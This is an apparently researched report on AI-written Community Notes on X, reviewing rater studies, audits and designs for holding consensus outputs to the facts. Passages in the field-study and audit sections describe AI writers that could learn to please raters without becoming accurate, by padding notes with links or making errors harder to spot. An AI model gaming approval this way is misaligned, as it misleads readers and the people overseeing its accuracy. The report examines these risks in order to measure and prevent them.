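A developer who doubles an AI writer's hit rate from 10% to 20% can get 20 times as many helpful notes onto X, after subtracting the unhelpful ones. This rewards accuracy when raters catch mistakes, but it also penalises accurate notes that raters disagree about.

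Suppose an AI writer submits 500 notes a day with a hit rate of 20%. Its developer replaces 100 of them with notes on immigration, which have a hit rate of 5%. The overall hit rate falls to 17% and the daily limit falls to 320, even if all the new notes are true. The developer would have a good reason to go back to easier subjects.

### More notes, but no accuracy figure

The Community Writer wrote 41% of the notes proposed in June 2026. Its notes made up 52% of those displayed and received 55% of all views of displayed notes. It used only 22% of contributors' ratings. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had no note from a human writer. Across all writers, the number of notes reaching helpful status each day has risen by 86% since X first admitted AI writers in September 2025.

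AI writers' share of visible Community Notes on X grew quickly. In November 2025, CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* identified eight AI accounts that wrote between 5 and 10% of the notes visible each day. Eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

If the new notes are as accurate as the old ones, this is a considerable improvement, because the main known weakness of Community Notes was that it left so many misleading posts uncorrected. But Miller and colleagues don't measure accuracy separately from ratings. They count a note as "low quality" if raters found it unhelpful or its author deleted it. As evidence of accuracy, they cite Allen and colleagues' study of vaccine notes, which covers one subject and predates AI note writers on X.

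### How raters judged AI notes in the field

Two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. They inferred each rater's political side from past ratings, as X does. These are the average shares of raters who called a note helpful:

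| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Centre | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% |

Even so, only 13.1% of the AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. The AI writer could not start until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually arrived later and got fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had a slightly higher average score (0.21 against 0.18). When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the ratings were equal 71.0% of the time, the AI note was rated higher 15.8% of the time, and the human note 13.2%.

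Raters can also give reasons for their ratings. The first two rows below show how often they chose a reason when they rated a note helpful or somewhat helpful. The other rows cover ratings of somewhat helpful or not helpful.

| Reason | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |
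| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |

Raters credited the AI notes more often than human notes for their sources and neutral language. But raters with complaints called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often, and the small difference could be due to chance. Because AI notes drew fewer complaints overall, a smaller share of all their raters probably thought they were wrong. That would still be weak evidence of accuracy, since a rater who believes a false note has no reason to call it incorrect.

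Li and Bakker also checked the cited websites against independent reliability ratings. On a scale from 0 to 5 for factual reporting, the AI writer's sources averaged 3.48 and the human writers' 3.21. The ratings covered only 58% of the AI writer's links and 38% of the human writers'. A note may also cite a reliable website that doesn't support its claim, as experts had found in some health notes. Li and Bakker did not have experts grade whether the notes were true.

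Nobody had trained this AI writer on ratings either. It used Grok for research and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini for writing, with instructions to write notes that people with different viewpoints would find helpful, and it ran its drafts through X's filter for opinionated notes. The study therefore shows that an AI system can win approval on both sides without reinforcement learning from community feedback, but not how such training would affect accuracy.

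It does suggest one way the training could go wrong. Human notes with more links got higher ratings, but AI notes with more links did not. Perhaps extra links show that a human writer took care, whereas an AI writer can easily add them to any note. A reward model trained mostly on human notes might still give extra credit for links, and so teach the AI writer to add more of them without making its notes more accurate. This would be an example of the causal variant of Goodhart's law.

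The AI writer's advantage in ratings was largest on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are easy to find. It had little or no advantage on AI-generated images and videos, which it had no special tools to detect. We would expect this pattern if raters were responding partly to good evidence. But a confident note that cites an authority might also do well with raters who never open the link.

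### When people help to revise the notes

In Collaborative Notes, contributors' suggestions give them more influence over what Grok writes. The system also rejects drafts that score low on an AI estimate of their accuracy, so approval is not the only test. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* covers all 19,146 versions of these notes up to 5 May 2026.

The most common kind of suggestion (40.1%) challenged a claim in the note. Grok was much more likely to adopt criticism of sources than statements of opinion:

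| Kind of suggestion | Share of all suggestions | Share adopted at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| Criticises the sources | 7.3% | 37.7% |
| Changes the wording or format | 4.1% | 31.3% |
| Objects to AI-written notes | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Expresses a value judgment | 6.7% | 1.2% |

This is encouraging because a system that simply accepted its critics' suggestions would presumably adopt more of their opinions. Grok was also more likely to adopt suggestions that contained checkable details or links.

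Notes usually became more popular as Grok revised them, though the rise was rarely steady. When a revision adopted a challenge to the note's main claim, the note's helpfulness score rose by 0.085 more than it otherwise would have, about a fifth of the score a note needs to be displayed. These challenges may have corrected mistakes, but nobody checked whether they did.

Other results suggest that the gain in approval may have little to do with accuracy. Changes to wording or format came with almost the same increase, 0.081, and suggestions with checkable evidence did not come with larger increases than those without it. But the analysis covers only 285 revisions, too few to rule out a modest benefit from evidence.

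Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. This is probably partly because too few people rated them, since half of the collaborative notes had five or fewer raters. Collaborative notes could still improve coverage, because 76.5% of the posts they addressed had no other proposed note.

### Has anyone else checked the facts?

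Outside evaluations have mostly relied on the same ratings. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, examines 31,464 notes that AI accounts wrote between September 2025 and March 2026. Among notes that got a final verdict, raters found 88.8% of AI notes helpful, compared with 68.5% of human notes. The institute calls this an advantage in quality, but only about a fifth of the AI notes got a verdict, and the verdict measures raters' approval.

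Many of the rejected notes the think tank cites were accurate but missed the point. One correctly identified the origin of a character in a meme, but the post was a joke. "Note not needed" was the most common complaint, appearing in 50.6% of the "not helpful" ratings on AI notes. Training on approval could reduce this fault without making notes less accurate, because an AI writer can learn not to annotate jokes while still writing the same notes on factual claims.

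Journalists have found AI notes that were plainly false. In October 2025, an AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note claiming that a new MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes on X*, reports that this account was then the programme's most prolific writer. Another AI note treated Donald Trump's presidency as having ended in 2021, although he was in office again.

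Raters approved neither note, so the filter worked. But screenshots of the draft about Boston spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated its claim in a post that was later deleted. CJR found numerous other AI notes that were inaccurate or left out crucial context, but did not estimate how common they were.

The 29 fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* thought AI note writers could support professional fact-checking but not replace it. They expected the AI to be fast and to cover more posts, but worried about factual errors and wanted people to review the notes. These are informed opinions, and no published study appears to have measured the risk by having experts grade a random sample of AI-written notes.

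### The audit that would answer the question

To learn whether training on approval reduces accuracy, experts would need to grade notes from the same model before and after the training, along with human notes on the same posts. They shouldn't know who wrote each note or how raters had judged it. For each note, they would record whether its claims were true, whether its sources supported them and whether it left out an important fact. They should separately record whether the post needed a note, so that a pedantic note doesn't count as a false one.

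X already has some of the material. When drafts from CN Grok and the ordinary version of Grok both pass the filters, the Community Writer submits CN Grok's. On a random 10% of posts, it can submit the other draft too. Experts could grade these pairs now, but the comparison would be imperfect because the two models use different prompts and both drafts have already passed filters that predict approval. X would also need to supply drafts that the filters rejected and notes that the Community Writer deleted.

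Grading drafts alone would not be enough, because training could make a model more accurate while making its remaining errors harder to spot. In this invented example, the model writes 1,000 drafts before training and another 1,000 afterwards:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False drafts | 100 | 50 |
| True notes that raters approve | 180 | 285 |
| False notes that raters approve | 5 | 15 |
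| Share of approved notes that are false | 2.7% | 5.0% |

The trained model writes half as many false drafts, but readers see three times as many false notes because raters approved 30% of the false drafts after training, up from 5% before. Wen and colleagues found a similar rise in approval of wrong answers when they trained models on human ratings, although their models hardly became more accurate. The audit should therefore report both how often each model makes mistakes and how often raters on both sides approve them. To avoid putting known falsehoods on X, researchers could recruit raters for a separate survey, as De and colleagues did for Supernotes.

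If 95% of notes were accurate before training, experts would need to grade about 430 notes from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 90%, and about 1,050 to detect a fall to 92%. The sample should include plenty of notes on elections, immigration and wars, because a random selection of displayed notes would contain many easy cases. Professional fact-checkers often disagree, so at least two should grade each note independently, and the results should include how often they disagreed.

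## Designs that hold consensus outputs to the facts

An audit can show how often AI-written notes are false, but it doesn't stop false ones from winning. To prevent that, designers can add a factual constraint, a rule that an output must meet some standard of accuracy however popular it is. They can also change what a mediator writes, how it combines people's answers and when it publishes. Researchers have tested parts of these designs, mostly on fact-checking systems rather than on groups trying to agree.

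### Putting accuracy into the objective

In the earlier example about hospital funding, both sides believed that foreign aid takes up a quarter of the budget, when it takes up a hundredth. Of three drafts, the false one had the highest bridging score. Suppose fact-checkers now also score each draft's accuracy from 0 to 100. The vague draft gets 50, because it says nothing false but leaves out every fact that matters. The simplest way to combine the two numbers is a weighted sum:

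score = (1 − w) × bridging score + w × accuracy

| Draft | Bridging score | Accuracy | Score if w = 0.1 | Score if w = 0.3 | Score if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 35 | 95 | 41 | 53 | **65** |
| Vague | 65 | 50 | 63.5 | **60.5** | 57.5 |
| False but pleasing to both | 75 | 10 | **68.5** | 55.5 | 42.5 |

The false draft wins if w is below 0.2, the vague one if w is between 0.2 and 0.4, and the accurate one if w is above 0.4. A designer has to pick w without any obvious way to justify the choice. Enough approval can also outweigh a serious mistake. With w at 0.3, an equally false draft that 90% of each group liked would score 66 and beat all three.

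The mediator can prevent this by discarding every draft below a minimum accuracy and picking the most popular of the rest. With a minimum of 40, the vague draft wins, and with a minimum of 60, only the accurate draft is left. If the designer also requires 50% approval in each group, no draft qualifies and the mediator issues no statement, much as Community Notes often shows no note.

The strictest option is to rank drafts by accuracy and use approval only to break ties. But this would choose a draft scoring 95 for accuracy that one side hates over a draft scoring 94 that everyone accepts. Accuracy scores are rarely that precise, so a sensible version would treat close scores as ties.

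The evidence on these objectives is thin. Wei and colleagues used a weighted sum in which AI prosecutors lost points for forbidden tactics. The prosecutors used those tactics less and still became more persuasive. X applies a floor to Collaborative Notes by rejecting drafts with low estimated accuracy, but no published study seems to have measured the floor's effect.

Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes a weighted sum for machine mediators that rewards approval, coverage of the main clusters of opinion and attention to minorities, and penalises omitting important criticisms. It has no term for accuracy, so if every cluster repeats the wrong figure for foreign aid, the coverage term would favour a draft that repeats it. Zaghouani presents the framework as a blueprint and has not yet tested it.

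A floor becomes less reliable as the mediator writes more drafts. Suppose a checker passes 10% of false drafts, and false drafts are always more popular than true ones. If 6 of 16 drafts are false, there is a 47% chance that one passes and wins. If 40 of 100 are false, the chance is over 98%. The example is extreme, but it shows why a checker that works well on ordinary drafts may fail when the mediator picks the most popular of many. A designer could reduce the risk by having people check the winner again before the group votes on it.

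### Checking a draft claim by claim

An automated check usually splits the draft into claims, searches for evidence on each one, marks it supported, refuted or unsettled, and then corrects or removes the refuted claims. In the false hospital draft, the system should compare "a quarter of the budget" with the public accounts and mark that claim refuted. It should leave alone the view that hospitals deserve more money, because that is a value judgment.

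Finding the evidence is often the hardest part of fact-checking. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model 293 claims to check. In one condition, the model searched a small collection of passages that human annotators had used to judge the claims. In the other, it searched the full sources, including about 20 million passages from Wikipedia. Accuracy was 17 to 29 percentage points lower with the full sources, and more elaborate search methods did not recover the loss.

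The model also made mistakes when it had the evidence. In the easy condition, the system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite answer, although the model had all the necessary evidence for 33 of them. The model did not reach a verdict in 15 of those 33 cases, and in the other 18 the system's safeguards overturned its verdict. One claim was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions. The model found the right passage and reasoned that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. A safeguard detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information". On a set of real-world claims, such safeguards lowered accuracy by six points, to 65%.

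An automated fact-checker that does well on one subject may not do well on another. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) found in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* that the system that did best on biomedical claims scored 0.70 out of 1 on them, but only about 0.31 on climate claims from social media. Giving systems the right evidence raised their accuracy by 14 to 22 points.

Both studies used models well behind the best available, and stronger ones do better. He and colleagues built politically slanted chatbots on GPT-5.1 with web search, which labelled 80 to 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the chatbot's slant and whether the headline was true. But the researchers had taken the false headlines from fact-checking sites and told the chatbots to cite such sites where possible, so some of this success came from the chatbots looking up the answers.

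In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to reproduce the verdicts of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, on a six-point scale. Standard models scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1 from memory, and web search helped moderately. The best reached 0.90 with a database of summarised PolitiFact articles, which included the article about the claim in question and its verdict. A mediator could use such a database for claims that politicians repeat, but it would help little with a new claim about one town's budget.

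*SciTrue* (2026) describes a contest entry that checked scientific claims using models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Several ways of combining the models' answers scored 72.2%. The score rose to 93.5% when the system also used the fact that the claims came in pairs, a clue that an ordinary draft wouldn't provide.

A second AI checker gives some protection, but less than an independent expert would. Wack and Warren compared Grok's verdicts on posts with those of Perplexity, another AI system. When Perplexity could reach a clear verdict, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Wack and Warren point out that the two systems may sometimes make the same mistake.

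Errors also add up over a whole statement. If a checker is right about 90% of claims and its mistakes are independent, it will get every claim right in a five-claim statement only 59% of the time.

### Health notes that start from the evidence

*Better with Experience* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoNote, a system that writes Community Notes about health. EvoNote first identifies the claims that need checking. It then searches the web and must open at least one page before writing, and it can decline to write if the evidence is too weak. An AI judge reviews each attempt, and the system saves the lessons for later notes. For example, it might learn to look up the original source and the denominator when a post quotes a statistic.

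The researchers tested EvoNote on 1,200 posts that already had human-written notes. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged whether each note cited relevant evidence and represented it correctly. These are the averages across posts with text, images and video:

| Notes | Share that passed both checks |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 54% |
| EvoNote without claim analysis or saved lessons | 74% |
| EvoNote without saved lessons | 80% |
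| Full EvoNote | 89% |

Identifying the claims first therefore seems to add about 6 points, and using the saved lessons about 9. The comparison with people is less fair, because the researchers chose posts so that X's raters had rejected half of the human notes. Also, doctors did not grade the notes for this table.

EvoNote takes under two minutes per note on average, so a careful search need not delay a note much. But contributors on X did not rate its notes, so we don't know whether both political sides would have approved them. Fu and colleagues recommend that people review every note before it appears. They also warn that a wrong lesson could persist in the system's memory, and that evidence on political subjects may be more contested than evidence on health.

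### Facts that a draft leaves out

A claim-by-claim check would pass the vague hospital draft, because finding an omission requires something to compare the draft with.

Researchers have started to build systems that detect misleading omissions in news. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) describes a system that compares a headline and its image with the full article, then edits the headline if it gives a misleading impression. The edits depend heavily on whether the system has first detected the omission and explained it well. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes a model that writes out the missing fact as a sentence, which a person could then check.

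Not every omission is misleading, however. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) identifies eight common types of omission, such as leaving out background, comparative figures or possible consequences. One type, simplifying complex issues, was more common in real news than in misinformation. A checker that failed summaries for any omission would reject most good ones.

A mediator could instead require every draft to include the facts on an expert list, like the one suggested earlier for evaluations. For the hospitals, the list might contain aid's share of the budget, the cost of the hospital plan and the amount that each main alternative would raise. A draft would fail if it omitted any of these, and the vague draft omits all three. Vetted briefing materials, like those used in deliberative polls, would be a good source for the list.

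Members' own contributions could supply further items for the list. In the 2022 example about speed limits, comparing the draft with the three opinions would have shown that it left out the point about road deaths. Zaghouani's penalty for omitted criticisms works in a similar way. Neither method can recover a fact that nobody contributed, so catching a shared error requires a list from outside the group.

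The list is only a partial answer. The people who write it may overlook something, and a short statement has room for only a few facts. The writers also gain influence over the outcome, since two lists of equally true facts could support different policies. No published experiment appears to have tested such a list with a machine mediator.

### Who decides what counts as a fact?

Every design so far gives somebody the power to overrule what the group would have approved. If the public distrusts the checker, people may reject a statement because it passed the check, and the mediator then loses the approval that made its output useful. The distrust may also be justified. DeVerna and colleagues found that models with web search cited sources that leaned strongly liberal, as measured by who shared them on Twitter.

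Experiments by He and colleagues showed that people tend to follow even a fact-checking chatbot from the other side, whether or not it is right. Trust in a true headline rose by about 1 point on a five-point scale when the chatbot called it true, and fell by about as much when the chatbot called it false. So a fact-checking gate could persuade both sides and still do harm when it is wrong.

When participants could choose their fact-checker, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Letting each side use its preferred fact-checker would probably leave a group with two sets of facts.

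Supporters of a factual constraint can offer four replies:

- **Keep the gate narrow.** It would block only claims that strong evidence contradicts, and let unsettled claims through with a label. This limits the checker's power, and a checker that often abstains would then let errors through instead of blocking true claims.
- **Publish the evidence.** Anyone could then see why a claim failed.
- **Allow appeals.** In Zaghouani's proposal, participants can challenge any clause that misrepresents them, normally up to three times per round, and get an answer within four hours. If enough of them object, for example 20%, the group must reconsider the text. A mediator could accept challenges about facts in the same way.
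- **Let both sides choose the checkers.** America in One Room did something similar when experts with opposing views vetted its briefing materials.

Of these designs, publishing the evidence has the most experimental support. He and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fact-checks worked better when they gave more detail or explained how a warning label came about. Those studies measured the effect on readers, not whether a divided group would accept a gate on its own statement. America in One Room shows that joint vetting is practical, but the organisers did not compare it with vetting by one side. Narrow gates and appeals seem to be untested in machine mediation.

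Joint checking also involves a trade-off between blocking false claims and letting true ones through. Suppose each side's checker catches 90% of false claims and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones, and their errors are independent. If both must reject a claim to block it, they stop 81% of false claims and only 1% of true ones. If either can block it, they stop 99% of false claims but also 19% of true ones. The first rule seems better for keeping both sides' trust, but a false belief that the checkers share would still get through.

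A direct test would randomly assign divided groups to a mediator with no fact-checking gate, one run by a single organisation, or one whose checkers both sides had chosen. Researchers would then measure how accurate each statement was, how much approval it received and how much each side trusted the process.

### Separating facts from choices

A single approval vote doesn't show why people reject a draft. Group B may have disliked the accurate hospital draft because it doubted the figure for aid, or because it opposed the tax rise. If the mediator splits the draft into sections, people can accept the fact and still reject the policy.

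| Section | Example | What decides whether an item belongs here |
|---|---|---|
| Established facts | Foreign aid is about a hundredth of the budget | The evidence |
| Contested facts | How many doctors would leave if taxes rose | Weak or conflicting evidence |
| Value choices | Whether better hospitals justify higher taxes | Members' votes |
| Minority report | Why some members would rather cut other services | The dissenters, subject to the same factual check |

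The third column matters as much as the headings. If the group voted on what belongs under established facts, it could list a shared error there. If one side could move a fact to the contested section just by objecting to it, the format would produce false balance.

The main argument for this format is that forcing consensus loses information. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) warns that panels seeking agreement can drift towards general statements and lose the conditions, exceptions and rival interpretations that make expert advice useful. The AI judges that Carro and colleagues studied were also less accurate when they had to agree than when they voted. The Finnish groups showed that people can work in a similar way to this format by writing common statements without settling the nuclear question, although nobody checked those statements for accuracy.

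Zaghouani would require each draft to include at least one minority criticism and a line naming any unresolved conflict of values. The system would also link each clause to the contributions behind it. To test a link, it would write the statement again without that contribution and check whether the clause changed. Zaghouani estimates that for 5,000 participants, computing would cost about $80 and people would need about four hours to review the results.

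Someone also has to judge the quality of the finished statement. *Agora* (2026), which describes a tool for teaching people to find consensus, scores quality separately from popularity. In its example, "the wage should be fair" may get high support but deserves a low quality score. One criterion is whether claims match the cited evidence. However, the AI judge's instructions supply only the statement, so a precise falsehood with an invented source might still score well.

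Labelling a claim "contested" could make people doubt it even when it is true. When chatbots called headlines "unverifiable" in two experiments by He and colleagues, trust in false headlines fell both times. Trust in true headlines fell by 0.63 points in the first experiment but rose by 0.19 in the second. Giving a level of confidence would be more informative, provided that about 80% of the claims marked "80% confident" turn out to be right.

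### Rewarding people who turn out to be right

Instead of checking the text, a designer can change whose judgment counts. In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for events with clear outcomes, and organisers score them once the outcome is known. A common penalty is

(stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gave an event an 80% chance loses 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Over many forecasts, people do best by stating what they really believe, even if the rest of their group would disapprove.

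The Good Judgment Project, a research team led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, won one such forecasting tournament. Its best method gave the actual outcome a probability above 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts across 200 questions, according to *Research summary prediction polling*.

A mediator could use this for factual premises. Before the town votes on its speed limit, members could forecast next year's road deaths with and without the change. But the town will see only one of those outcomes, and it may need to decide long before the result is known. Test questions give a faster result. *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation* describes methods that ignore the votes of people who did badly on training cases with known answers. In a political dispute, the choice of test questions would need protection from bias, and people might object to losing their vote.

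### The surprisingly popular answer

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose a rule that needs no answer key. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. The rule then selects the answer that is "more popular than people predict".

Suppose a mediator asks whether foreign aid takes up more than a tenth of the budget. The correct answer is no, but three-quarters of people on both the left and the right say yes.

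| Answer | Share who give it | Their average prediction of how many will say no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (wrong) | 75% | 10% |
| No (right) | 25% | 20% |

The average prediction for "no" is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 20% = 12.5%. Since 25% actually say no, "no" is surprisingly popular and wins. A bridging score would have chosen "yes", which has 75% support on both sides. The rule is unusual among the designs here because it can correct a shared error using only people's answers.

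It works because people who know an uncommon fact often also know the common mistake. Someone who has looked up the aid budget may remember being surprised by it, and so expect others to get it wrong. People who make the mistake have no reason to expect many others to disagree.

However, people with an eccentric false belief may also know that they are in the minority. Suppose 10% of people believe that a moon landing was faked and predict that 20% agree with them, while everyone else predicts 5%. The average prediction is 6.5%, less than the actual 10%, so the hoax is surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues prove that their rule gives the best answer under certain assumptions about voters, but a case like this would violate those assumptions.

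Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, compared the rule with a simple majority in three studies of future events:

| Predictions | Majority correct | Surprisingly popular answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| 216 football games, students with the best quiz scores | 59.0% | 60.2% |
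| 110 US elections, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| 110 US elections, participants with the best quiz scores | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games, mostly knowledgeable participants | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The rule did slightly better among knowledgeable people, but the largest gain was about six games out of 465, and all of these differences could be due to chance. Among self-described election experts, it did worse than the majority, 71.8% against 77.3%. Future events are a hard test because nobody knows the answer yet. The rule should help more with facts that a minority already knows, and Rutchick and colleagues say earlier work had shown this for questions such as state capitals.

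AI delegates may not be able to replace people under this rule. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) found that the rule did no better than a majority vote among language models, and suggests that models have less of the systematic bias the rule corrects. Shao's agents shared errors on the relabelled card puzzle, but the rule would help there only if some agents knew the right answer and expected the others to get it wrong.

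The rule requires each person to answer only one extra question per claim. Extending it to a choice between drafts takes more work, because a full prediction would cover every possible ranking, and 16 drafts can be ranked in about 21 trillion ways. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) therefore asks people to predict only the others' top choice or a single ranking.

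People who understand the rule can also manipulate it. If the "yes" voters in the aid example claimed to expect 40% of people to say no, the average prediction for "no" would rise to 35%. "No" would then be less popular than predicted, and "yes" would win. Rewarding accurate predictions would discourage this. Rutchick and colleagues gave a weekly $10 prize for them in the basketball study, but that might not tempt someone who cares deeply about winning a political dispute.

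### Publishing notes by precedent

To release notes that are held back by too few ratings, Laprevotte proposed in November 2026 that the platform publish a note once its ratings are at least as good as those of notes it has already published. The rule compares eight measures, four for each side of the political line: the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of raters and the number of strongly partisan raters. A note appears if it meets these conditions:

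1. It does at least as well as five earlier published notes on all eight measures.
2. No rejected note did at least as well as it on all eight.
3. It has a minimum amount of support, equivalent to about eight typical ratings.
4. It would still pass after one more strongly negative rating from either side.

Laprevotte replayed 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. The rule would have published 75.4% of the notes that X published, and 35,945 that X didn't. When both published a note, the rule did so a median of 0.9 hours earlier. Used alongside X's current system, it would increase the number of published notes by 39%.

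X sometimes asks randomly chosen users to rate a note, which gives a less partisan check. The notes added by the rule seem about as popular with these users as the notes that only X published. The share of ratings that were "helpful" was 85.8% for the added notes, 86.5% for notes that only X published, and 92.0% for notes that both X and the rule published. But about a third of the added notes that were admitted early would have failed the rule by the time X normally locks a note's status, so X would need to keep checking them.

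The rule makes it harder to suppress notes but easier to promote them. One established account could suppress 5.6% of the notes it targeted, compared with 24.4% under the current system. Five accounts working together could get 17.7% of their targets published, up from 4.0%.

None of this checks whether a note is accurate. The precedents are patterns of ratings, so a note about vaccines can qualify because people once rated notes about a football transfer in a similar way. If raters on both sides missed an error in the past, their ratings of that false note can help another false note qualify. The rule would also do little for corrections like those in the Los Angeles mayoral race, where raters disagreed, because strong opposition from one side counts against a note.

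Laprevotte suggests giving more weight to precedents with similar content. A platform could go further and, whenever a claim returns, reuse its expert-verified correction without a new vote. Readers would get accurate corrections sooner, but mistaken ones would spread just as fast, so the platform would need a way to withdraw every copy at once.
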